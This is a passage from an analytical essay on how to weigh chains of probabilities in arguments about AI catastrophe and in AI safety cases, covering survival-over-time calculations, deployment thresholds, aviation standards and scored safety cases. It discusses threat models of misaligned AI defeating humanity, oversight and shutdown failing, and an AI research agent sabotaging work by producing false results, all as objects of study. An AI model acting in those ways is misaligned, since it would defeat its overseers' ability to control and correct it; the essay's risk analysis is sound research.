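A condition is necessary for survival only if failing it leads to ruin. A reader called titotal objected that Soares had left out a step by assuming that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Titotal also pointed out that an AI could do things we don't want without causing extinction.

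Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied in the comments, though Soares did not. Bensinger argued that human intelligence is easy to exceed, because evolution barely selected people for scientific ability and the average person cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed what people had learned about the board game Go over 2,500 years, after playing against itself for about 72 hours. Bensinger called this a strong hint about science, but not a proof.

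MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) supports Bensinger with another disjunctive argument. AI that can do science at a human level could quickly pull ahead of us through speed, mathematical ability, more hardware or skill at improving hardware, and any one of these would be enough. For humanity to have time to adapt, AI would have to land near the human level and stay there. These are good reasons to expect AI to outthink us, but they don't settle whether that is enough to defeat us. Titotal doubted that it is, and the blogger's fifth stage is about the same question.

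The objection applies to most of Soares's list. If a team leaks its technology, ruin follows only if somebody uses the leak to build a misaligned AI, nobody stops that AI, and it can win. Each of his routes to ruin is therefore a short chain, and the chains share links, such as alignment being hard. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's six conditions, which must all hold for catastrophe, with Soares's, any one of which is enough. Both accounts can be right if each of Soares's failures would make all six of Carlsmith's conditions true.

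Another reader, RAB, complained that Soares had ignored the possibilities of a huge effort after a warning shot, slow progress once AGI is near, and AGI being further away than people think. The first complaint is unfair, since Soares had discussed warning shots and called it wishful thinking to hope they would wake people up. The point about time is better, because Soares had said in his comments on Carlsmith that most of our chance of surviving to 2070 came from having more time than he expected. That hope looks weaker now, in 2026. Bensinger replied only that the post was meant to explain why Soares sees ruin as disjunctive.

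### Surviving again and again

Even solving alignment once might not be enough. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls a plan that would solve it "necessary but not sufficient to avoid doom". Developers would have to carry out the plan correctly, and their AI would then have to deal with the problem that some other group will sooner or later build a misaligned superintelligence. If nothing puts an end to that danger, humanity has to survive each new system and each new year:

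P(surviving n years) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Here each r is the risk in one year, given that humanity has survived until then. In the imaginary century that Harms described, every r is 1%, which is how he got a 63% chance of ruin. He meant this as a warning, not a forecast, but if a constant risk of 1% a year were real, the 63% would be correct. Over longer periods, even much smaller risks become serious:

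| Risk each year | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | less than one in a trillion |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give reasons to think the risk would persist. They consider a future in which AI is extremely powerful and misaligned, and people survive by detecting dangerous systems and disabling them. Every safeguard of this kind depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor who can miss what an AI is doing or a shutdown switch that can fail. They think oversight would have to be nearly perfect for humanity to last a few thousand years while AI keeps getting more powerful. For a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years, the risk would have to average about one in 28,000 a year.

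An obvious objection is that AI will help make AI safer, perhaps faster than it becomes more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety will not always keep pace with danger, because new capabilities will occasionally appear that existing safety methods cannot handle. The risk from these periods of transitional danger accumulates even if there is almost no risk between them. For example, ten such periods, each with a 5% chance of destruction, would leave about a 60% chance of survival.

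They don't expect the process to settle down either, because as long as AI systems are safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful and may be tempted to give up a little control for a lot of power. But the authors don't estimate how often dangerous periods would come or how bad each would be, so their argument is much stronger about the next three thousand years than about this century.

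The authors also describe oversight as only one of four ways to survive, any of which would be enough. A worldwide ban on dangerous AI would have the same problem as oversight, because it would have to last for millennia. The authors note that none of their examples of learning from accidents has restrained a technology for nearly that long. But if science cannot produce such powerful AI, survival doesn't depend on repeated success. On this view, there are a few alternative ways to survive, and some of them are very long chains.

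Soares hopes to shorten the chain. In his comments on Carlsmith, he wrote that humanity needs a "pivotal action", such as using an AI to stop any other AI from destroying the world. If that worked, most of the later risk would disappear. His fifteen conditions apply to one very difficult period, whereas Cappelen and colleagues describe a recurring danger. So it would be a mistake to multiply his odds by theirs as if humanity had to survive both in full.

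### Which replies work against both chains

Humanity might survive with many of the conditions only partly met. *Success without dignity*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes survival through measures that could work, though it is easy to name ways they could fail. It concedes that many people will find this picture vague and wishful. But the odds improve greatly if a few conditions can fail. With ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is 0.1%, and the chance of meeting at least seven is 17%. Carlsmith made a similar objection to a list of three requirements that Soares had proposed. He thought we might survive even if AGI came within twenty years, and that even a field that was not very competent might solve an easy version of alignment.

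This reply also works against the chain to catastrophe, but less well. Developers might deploy a dangerous AI by accident, without the incentives that Carlsmith's argument requires, or they might botch alignment even if it is easy. Carlsmith accepted that such things could happen but doubted that they made up close to half of the danger. Some of his premises are also nearly part of what catastrophe means, since AI can hardly disempower humanity for good unless humanity loses control. Most of Soares's conditions are not tied to survival in that way.

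The reply that early success makes later success more likely applies to both sides. A humanity that has solved alignment has shown some competence, and an AI that has got past every alignment method is more likely to win. But Carlsmith pointed out that how hard alignment is has little to do with when AGI arrives or how well governments respond, so good policy is weak evidence that the technical problem is easy. He advised finding whatever links the steps and making it a separate premise. For Soares's list, that means asking how likely humanity is to be competent, and then how likely a competent humanity is to survive.

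**Yearly risk may fall.** The total chance of ruin can't exceed the sum of the yearly risks. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the sum is 10%, so humanity has at least a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it falls by only a hundredth every year, the eventual chance of ruin is 63%. We may also learn that the risk was never there. Suppose AI is equally likely to carry a 2% risk every year or none at all. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in Harms's example, but the chance of ruin over a century is 43% instead of 63%.

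These replies apply only to the argument from repetition. Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog each describe a single route to catastrophe, so their arguments don't involve a yearly risk that could fall. The replies' success against Cappelen and colleagues depends on whether new capabilities keep bringing new dangers, since another dangerous period could follow a long quiet one.

Both chains are equally easy to pad. Soares counts leaking technology and leaking insights separately, and a critic of doom could split "the AI wins" into just as many parts. The choice of time unit can also matter a great deal. Harms's example gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each year. Someone who assumes 99% for each month instead, because that also sounds modest, will get about a six in a million chance of surviving the century. The monthly figure would have to be about 99.92% to match 99% a year, and few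 people's intuitions are that precise. Estimating the chance of surviving the century directly is a useful check. Anyone who puts it at 90% should put the average yearly risk at about 0.1%, a tenth of what Harms's example assumes.

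## The view that the discount is equal but safety needs more confidence

The chain-length penalty can weaken two arguments equally and still matter much more for one of them, because some decisions require more confidence than others. The conclusion of the earlier ten-step argument is about 60% likely. If that conclusion is that AI will cause a catastrophe, 60% is ample reason for concern, and even 6% would be. If it is that a system is safe, the argument leaves up to 40% of the probability unaccounted for. The chance of catastrophe may be lower than 40%, since a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety contains a mistake, but most people would want a stronger argument than this before boarding a plane.

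On this view, skeptics are right to multiply the probabilities of the steps in a risk argument. But deployment requires more confidence than precautions do, so a risk argument can still justify precautions after a discount that would leave a safety argument too weak to justify deployment.

### A threshold for deployment

Suppose a developer can deploy a system now or wait. Deploying now brings a benefit B that waiting would not, and adds a chance p of a catastrophe that costs C. On average, deploying now is better than waiting by B − p × C, so the developer should deploy only if

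p × C < B, which means p < B / C

Two examples with invented figures show how the confidence needed depends on the stakes. Releasing a scheduling assistant this year would bring an extra $10 million, and its worst failure would cost $20 million. The developer can accept any chance of that failure below 50%, so a safety argument that gives 60% confidence is enough. Releasing a much more powerful system would bring an extra $1 billion, but a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The chance of catastrophe must then be below 0.01%, so 60% confidence in safety is far too low.

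The next table covers several limits on the chance of catastrophe. For each limit, it shows how likely each of ten steps must be for a safety argument to put the chance below the limit, and for a risk argument to put it above. The table assumes the worst case, that a catastrophe happens whenever the safety argument fails.

| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | Each step of a safety argument | Each step of a risk argument |
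|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 99.0% | 79.4% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 63.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.999% | 39.8% |

If the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe is 50%, safety and risk arguments need equally strong steps. Safety arguments need more confidence only when the harm from a catastrophe would be more than twice the benefit of deploying now.

### How demanding existing standards are

US aviation rules require failures that would kill several people, usually by destroying the plane, to be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of one in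 ten million. They later assumed that a plane's systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways and allowed each an equal share, or one in a billion.

In that last step, the regulators used the sum of doubts in reverse, choosing the total they could accept and dividing it among the parts. Someone who could accept 1% doubt in a ten-step safety argument could likewise allow 0.1% doubt in each step.

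The FAA generally won't accept a calculation by itself, because the data and assumptions behind it are uncertain. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic.

Testing alone could not establish such a low rate either. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that it would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. In practice, engineers start with good reasons to be perhaps 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, so each hour of successful testing supports a stronger conclusion. They also need assurance only for the first few months and the first few planes, whose record then supports further use. One in a billion is therefore a failure rate, and engineers don't have to be 99.9999999% sure of the argument for it. But this method depends on surviving the early failures, which may not be possible with AI.

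Engineers also measure reliability in "nines": 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.99% is four. The ten-step argument at 60% has about 0.4 of a nine. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, say that most risks become acceptable at some level of reliability but existential risks do not, because humanity cannot tolerate even one such failure. Taken literally, this would forbid any system with any existential risk, but they accept that zero risk is impossible, so it makes more sense as advice to keep adding nines. In their simplified model, each extra nine makes civilization last ten times as long on average.

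Official AI documents set a much lower standard. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) warned that policymakers would often have to weigh benefits and risks without much scientific evidence. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that developers still could not give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system would avoid particular harmful behaviors. Companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical risk limits, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

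The laws that Bengio and colleagues describe mostly require companies to follow procedures and disclose information. The EU's AI Act sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements. A voluntary code advises developers of the most advanced models on evaluating them, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. In *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

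A number would be hard to verify, because tests that find no harm provide less evidence about rarer harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers 520 test prompts that produce no harmful answer. Someone who had thought harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should then give the higher rate only a 7% chance. If the two rates were 0.01% and 0.005%, the higher one would still have a 49% chance.

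Some proposals do include a number. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses the AI Futures Project's idea of having outside assessors limit the existential risk each leading company creates, for example to 1% a month. At that limit, a single company would create about an 11% risk over a year. Its hourly risk would be nearly 14,000 times what aviation allows for one type of failure, and it would fall on all of humanity rather than the people on one plane.

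The proposal looks more reasonable when compared with full-speed development, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe in the Project's worked example. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports that, in the same example, a regime of safety cases and government risk limits reduces that chance to about 40%. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, but they illustrate how a rule can be well worth having even if nobody could call the result safe.

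### Delay also has costs

The benefit of deploying now may be enormous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure disease and aging. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. If launching it would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy whenever

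(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

By this standard, a safety argument at 60% is more than good enough, and the risk argument needs the extra confidence. For the risk argument to show that the risk is above 97%, each of its ten steps would have to be about 99.7% likely.

The most important reply is that developers can also wait, while this model only compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom covers waiting in later models, where the best choice is usually to wait no more than a few years, unless the risk is very high and safety work is slow. His starting figures show why the size of the risk matters so much. If the risk is 40%, a year's delay raises life expectancy as long as safety work in that year reduces it to about 38.5% or lower. If the risk is below about 2.4%, which is just under the 2.6% that alarmed Bentham's Bulldog, a year's delay isn't worth it even if it would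 remove the risk completely.

The model also counts only people alive today. If future generations matter too, extinction is far worse, and Bostrom notes that very long delays can then be the best choice. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader complained that the calculation assumes away almost all moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse its moral standpoint all things considered, but it might be part of a more plausible view.

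*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. That risk is much lower than 97% but far higher than would be acceptable in aviation.

Delay may also be less harmful than it seems. In Gan's model, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along its original path, up to a year late. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The year is an estimate of how long a rival country would need to catch up, so a longer delay could let the rival do so.

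Competition also makes developers less likely to follow the threshold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally. The harm therefore cancels out when each compares leading with following, so even a much worse catastrophe would not deter them. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a state that fears catastrophe enough may pause out of self-interest. In both cases, a race changes what developers are likely to do, but it doesn't strengthen a weak safety argument.

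### What a risk argument has to support

Risk arguments also have to justify decisions, some of which are very expensive. A measure that costs K and removes a fraction f of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above K / (f × C), where C is the cost of the catastrophe. Suppose again that C is $10 trillion. A $1 billion research program that removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. A global ban that costs $2 trillion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 40%. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% would support the research but not the ban.

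People who want a ban have good replies. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk far above 40%, and if extinction is a hundred times worse than the example assumes, a risk of only 0.4% would justify a ban. A ban can also be lifted later, while extinction is permanent, although the deaths of people waiting for better medicine are permanent too.

The larger problem for a ban is that the case for it also depends on a chain of steps, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Suppose a ban would halve the risk if it succeeded, but has only the one-in-three chance that Harms calculated for his five steps. It then removes only about a sixth of the risk on average. In the first example, a $2 trillion ban would not be worth its price on those odds even if catastrophe were otherwise certain, though a ban that collapsed early would presumably cost less.

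Another objection is that a low bar lets any frightening story through. A story with ten steps, each only 40% likely, has about a one in 10,000 chance of being true, which is enough to stop the powerful system in the deployment example. Almost anyone can invent a story like that, and nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

Aviation has a partial answer. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part may fail, however unlikely this is, but it can set aside a theoretical failure whose physics is too implausible. Regulators can make such judgments because they have decades of experience with planes. They have much less experience with AI, so they will probably accept some implausible scenarios and reject some plausible ones. They can at least ask what evidence supports each step, and apply the same test to frightening scenarios about delaying AI, such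 as a pandemic that AI could have stopped. The low bar also applies to the total risk, and a scenario with a one in a million chance adds almost nothing to that total.

### The precautionary principle

People often defend a low bar for risk arguments by appealing to the precautionary principle. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh states the principle very roughly as a rule against policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Unlike the deployment threshold, this rule doesn't weigh the harm against the benefits. It seems to support banning powerful AI if the risk of extinction is great enough.

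Vredenburgh doubts that the principle requires a ban, or even always permits one, because the answer depends on how many decisions one considers together. Suppose a 1% risk of extinction is enough to trigger the principle, and companies release a hundred systems that each add a 0.1% risk. No single release triggers it, but together they create a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh thinks the principle may even favor a single release, because the benefits are large and the added risk is tiny. The threshold is probably vague too, so no additional release ever seems to be the one that crosses it.

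The principle doesn't specify whether to consider one release or all of them. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies already take the narrow view, judging a new model by how much risk it adds to that of existing technology. Vredenburgh expects politicians to do much the same, given how shortsighted they have been about climate change.

That would leave people hoping for an accident bad enough to bring about a ban but not bad enough to destroy humanity. A regulator who kept safety rules loose to allow such an accident would be using its victims merely as a means, which many moral views forbid.

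The deployment threshold handles this problem better because it counts every risk, however small. If extinction is assigned a cost of $10 trillion, which is surely too low, each 0.1% risk of it costs $10 billion, and a release has to bring at least that much benefit. Judging the hundred releases one at a time then gives nearly the same answer as judging them together. The threshold works only if somebody can estimate such small risks and make companies count the harm to everyone else.

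## What happens when safety cases are scored step by step

Some safety engineers give every claim in a safety case a probability and calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. This applies the chain-length penalty to safety arguments in full. The totals are very low, and engineers disagree about whether the arguments are really that weak or the method scores them too low because they are detailed. The dispute over AI catastrophe is much the same.

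### A seven-part argument about cyberattacks

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) scores part of a hypothetical safety case for an AI model that criminals might use for hacking. It follows Assurance 2.0, a method described in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022). Engineers first check that the claims logically establish the conclusion, then search for objections, and only then assign probabilities.

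The full case argues that the model isn't capable enough to make cyberattacks much worse. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the case also claims that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This rests on three claims:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within the next five days.
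- The developer takes the model offline within one day after that.

Each claim has evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. For the third claim, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. A final side-claim, that the three activities follow one another without delay, brings the number of inputs to seven.

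Barrett and colleagues chose probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence, purely as an illustration. With the side-claims included, the three claims come out like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Side-claim | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within a day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Update within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Offline within a day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Multiplying all the inputs, which treats them as independent, gives a confidence of about 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method gives 0, because the doubts in the table already add up to 130%. None of the individual figures looks terrible, but together they provide almost no support for the seven-day claim.

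Barrett and colleagues then asked what it would take to reach 95%. If all seven inputs are equally likely, each has to be about 99.3% likely, whichever of the two methods one uses. They doubted that anyone could achieve this for claims about future events and human organizations. The fragment is also only a small part of the full case, and even 95% could easily be too low for a dangerous system. The same calculation for longer arguments looks like this:

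| Number of inputs | Needed in each for 95% overall | Overall if each is 99.3% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 95% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 70% |
| 500 | 99.99% | 3% |

Real cases can be very large. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) mentions an industrial case with about 500 elements, though not all of them would need their own probability.

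The totals are low partly because of the assumptions behind them. Barrett and colleagues point out that a company might use the same people and budget for monitoring, updating and shutting down. If it does one of these well, it will probably do the others well, so the chance that all three claims are true is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. They also note that finishing one activity early leaves more time for the next. If detection takes two days but the update takes only three, the first claim is false and the company still meets the seven-day limit. The calculation leaves out this way of meeting the limit, just as a list of stages can leave out other routes to an event.

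### Why a more thorough case can score lower

Under both methods, adding a claim with any doubt lowers the total. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a case with more claims will tend to score lower, even if the extra claims are there only because its authors were more thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby had already demonstrated the problem with an argument in which every step combines three claims and a side-claim, all starting at 99% confidence. Confidence falls to 96% after one level of steps, 85% after two, 52% after three and 7% after four.

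Sometimes a lower score is correct. Suppose the developer forgot to include the claim that somebody has the authority to shut down a profitable product at short notice. Adding this claim lowers the score, which was too high without it. But if the developer only splits an existing claim into smaller parts, the score should stay the same because the system is as safe as before.

Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to let assessors adjust the result upward when a case takes smaller, better-justified steps. Their example comes from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. For less critical software, developers can argue directly that the code meets the high-level requirements, which describe what the software should do. For more critical software, they must show that the code meets a set of detailed requirements and that these meet the high-level ones. The second argument is longer and needs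 more evidence, but engineers trust it more because each step is much easier to verify.

As an illustration, the single leap might deserve 90% confidence and the two smaller steps 99% each, or about 98% together. Multiplication already favors the longer argument, so no adjustment is necessary. An upward adjustment helps only if the assessor has underrated the smaller steps.

This is essentially Yudkowsky's complaint about people who avoid probabilities near 100%. An assessor who never rates an input above 95% will give a seven-input case at most 70% and a fifty-input case at most 8%, however good the evidence is. The multiple-stage objection therefore works as well for a developer whose safety case scores badly as for someone who fears a catastrophe. Anyone who accepts the upward adjustment for a carefully divided safety case should also accept it for a carefully divided risk argument, such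 as Carlsmith's six premises.

Barrett and colleagues object that the adjustments are ad hoc and subjective, which makes scores harder to reproduce and compare. Incentives make this worse, because a developer who needs a high score has a reason to list too few claims, or to declare that all of them are unusually well justified. Yudkowsky suspected the opposite bias in motivated skeptics, who he thought would list too many stages. It seems better to revise the probability of each step than to adjust the total afterward, and to give a reason for each revision so that other people can dispute it.

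AI developers may also have less justification for an upward adjustment than aircraft engineers. The smaller steps in aviation rely on established theories of testing and verification. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers may not find comparable reasons to trust a finished machine-learning system, because it lacks the structure and design that could provide them. Dividing an AI safety case into smaller steps makes it more convincing only if somebody can verify those steps.

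### Different rules for different arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either multiplication or the sum of doubts for general use. They object that both methods always produce very low confidence in the final claim and largely ignore the shape of the argument. Their new method starts from the reason why a claim has several parts, and uses a different rule for each kind of reason. They illustrate the rules with three claims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

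| How the three claims support the conclusion | Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are linked | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Multiply conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important set of situations | Average | 85% |
| They largely repeat one another | Take the highest | 90% |
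| Each independently supports the whole conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

(The 76% assumes that the second claim is 89% likely if the first is true, and that the third is 95% likely if the first two are true.) The same three numbers can therefore justify almost any level of confidence above 55%, and counting the claims doesn't show which row to use.

Bloomfield and Rushby applied this to the cyberattack example. Each of its three claims builds on the previous ones, and Barrett and colleagues' wording already assumes that the earlier activities succeeded. The chain rule therefore applies, so multiplication, though a poor general rule, is correct for this AI safety argument. It gives the same 21.8% as the earlier calculation, before accounting for any doubt about delays between the activities.

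The averaging rule could easily mislead people about AI, because it removes the chain-length penalty even when an argument needs every claim to be true. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. Confidence that the system can handle these situations is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5%. That average makes sense if the system will face one of the situations and nobody knows which. But a model with millions of users will probably face all three, and it is safe only if it handles every one. If the three figures are independent, the chance of that is 68%.

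Padding a safety case can also raise its average confidence. If one claim is at 95% and another at 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because an assessor should have less confidence in each small part than in the whole. They are right about what an assessor should do, but the multiple-stage objection is that people don't change their probabilities enough when someone divides a claim differently.

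### An alignment argument in four claims

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make an argument much closer to the central worry about AI. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research, and want to show that the agent won't sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and training rewards them according to a judge's decision. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy, because an opponent can expose a false answer.

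The argument needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low during use, because the company keeps training it.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is 66%. To raise that to 95%, each claim would need a 98.7% chance. Buhl and colleagues treat each claim as true or false to keep the sketch readable, but they say a real safety case should preferably state the claims as probabilities.

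The first of the four claims itself depends on five smaller claims, including that training can find a good debating strategy in a realistic time and that the agent hasn't avoided strategies that training would have reinforced. The second depends on six, including that human judgments are accurate enough and that the simulated judge reproduces them well. Counting the third and fourth claims once each, there are at least thirteen claims. If each of the thirteen were 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true would be 51%. Reaching 95% overall would require 99.6% for each.

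Some of the claims are far below 99.6%. Buhl and colleagues call one mostly a hunch and list no evidence for it. They also don't know how to get robust evidence that the agent has explored enough strategies, and they call this a major gap. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, though they are hopeful about better techniques.

Multiplying thirteen separate guesses would still be too harsh on the safety case. One of the thirteen claims is that small errors in the debate don't change its result. In the form of debate considered here, the system gives no answer when this claim fails, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The third claim also relies on much the same training and judging as the first two, so it is much more likely to be true if they are.

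Developers can also choose how strong to make their claims. If they use the agent only where a few errors do little harm, they can accept a higher error rate, which makes the second and third claims easier to support. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar choice between claiming that a system poses no risk and making the weaker claim that the probability of serious harm is at most some small number. The weaker claim deserves more confidence, but it may not be enough to justify deployment.

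Engineers who find a weak step in a safety case can change the system to strengthen that step, whereas people who forecast catastrophe usually want to make the steps of their own argument false. A low score for a safety case therefore partly reflects problems the developer can still fix, as long as the fixes are made before deployment.

Buhl and colleagues suggest combining their argument with independent ones, so that a flaw in one would not necessarily ruin the whole case. Arguments that monitoring and restrictions will keep an untrustworthy AI from causing harm are also chains of reasoning.

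### Can anyone trust the scores?

Researchers have been proposing ways to score safety cases since the 1990s. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), tested twelve of these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the details to see whether the result would still make sense. They found implausible results for nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

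One of their cases resembles the dispute about counting stages. A system had 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them pointed strongly toward failure. The method still scored the claim that the system was safe at 0.765, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad. Graydon and Holloway then relabeled 19 of the hazards as one hazard. The score fell to 0.079, although the system and the evidence about its behavior were the same.

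With another method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

The evidence for the methods was thin. Most proposals offered an example that produced a plausible number. The best support Graydon and Holloway found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway found no plausible justification for relying on any of these methods to decide whether to use a critical system.

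Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids such results because engineers must establish that a case is logically sound before they score it. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved objection to one claim leaves every claim that depends on it unsupported, including the conclusion. This requirement works well for the hazard whose evidence pointed toward failure, since no competent assessor would accept the claim about it. It would presumably also stop the cyberattack case before anyone calculated a score, because detection within a day was only 48% likely.

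The check is less helpful with claims that seem true but are slightly doubtful, and it is these small doubts that add up in a long argument. Bloomfield and Rushby also support the new method with reasoning and worked examples, not with the tests that Graydon and Holloway had asked for. Those tests would show whether different assessors reach similar scores, whether a score stays similar when the same argument is reasonably set out in another way, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

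Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs more reproducible by having language models act as an expert panel. That could help with the first test, but Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported "medium" confidence would also be perfectly repeatable.

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on real safety cases, and 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods. One had a positive opinion, and the other five had no opinion or gave an unclear answer. Critics doubted that experts could turn their knowledge into reliable probabilities, and some warned that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Some also worried about having to defend the result to a regulator.

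This is better evidence of what practitioners do than of how well the methods work. The researchers recruited people they knew professionally, and only two of the 19 had used a numerical method on a real system. Eleven of the 13 critics knew about such methods but had not used one in practice.

All 19 relied on reviews by other people, and 12 had deliberately looked for reasons why a case might be wrong. One said the first such search at their organization found about 25 problems that earlier safety cases had missed, about a dozen of them hard to fix.

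### Whether to use numbers at all

Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples of how both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

Scores are most useful for comparing the parts of a case. In the cyberattack example, raising the evidence for quick detection from 60% to 90% would lift the product from about 22% to 33%, while raising the evidence for quick updates from 90% to 99% would lift it only to 24%. The developer should probably work on detection first, even if the 22% is badly wrong. Barrett and colleagues likewise found credible numbers very hard to produce but recommend the exercise because it leads to better safety cases.

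The total is much less reliable when most of its inputs are guesses, so a regulator shouldn't approve or reject a system based on the difference between 94% and 96%. But leaving out the numbers makes it easier to overlook how much doubt fifty "very likely" claims can add up to.

The engineers' objections also apply to risk arguments. The probabilities that Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog assigned are personal judgments about unfamiliar events too, and nobody can check them against a record of past cases. People can reasonably distrust multiplied guesses or use them cautiously, as long as they treat both sides the same way. It would be inconsistent to cite the blogger's 2.6% as a reason to relax and then refuse to multiply the steps of a safety case.

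### How one developer reports its confidence

Anthropic has published arguments of this kind about its own models, stating the conclusions in words instead of numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own misaligned goals and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models and reviewed the report, the argument covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models within a stated scope.

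"Very low" is ambiguous in the same way as "fair chance". One reader may take it to mean 1% and another 0.001%, and the difference could decide whether deployment is acceptable. Still, using words avoids implying more precision than the evidence can support.

A later report made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough to catch every problem. It also called several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

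Someone can consistently accept a conclusion while doubting some of the steps toward it, because other evidence may support the conclusion directly. In this case, the record of public use was part of that evidence. But that record exists only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it couldn't have supported the decision to release it. A few weeks without incident are also weak evidence about rare disasters.

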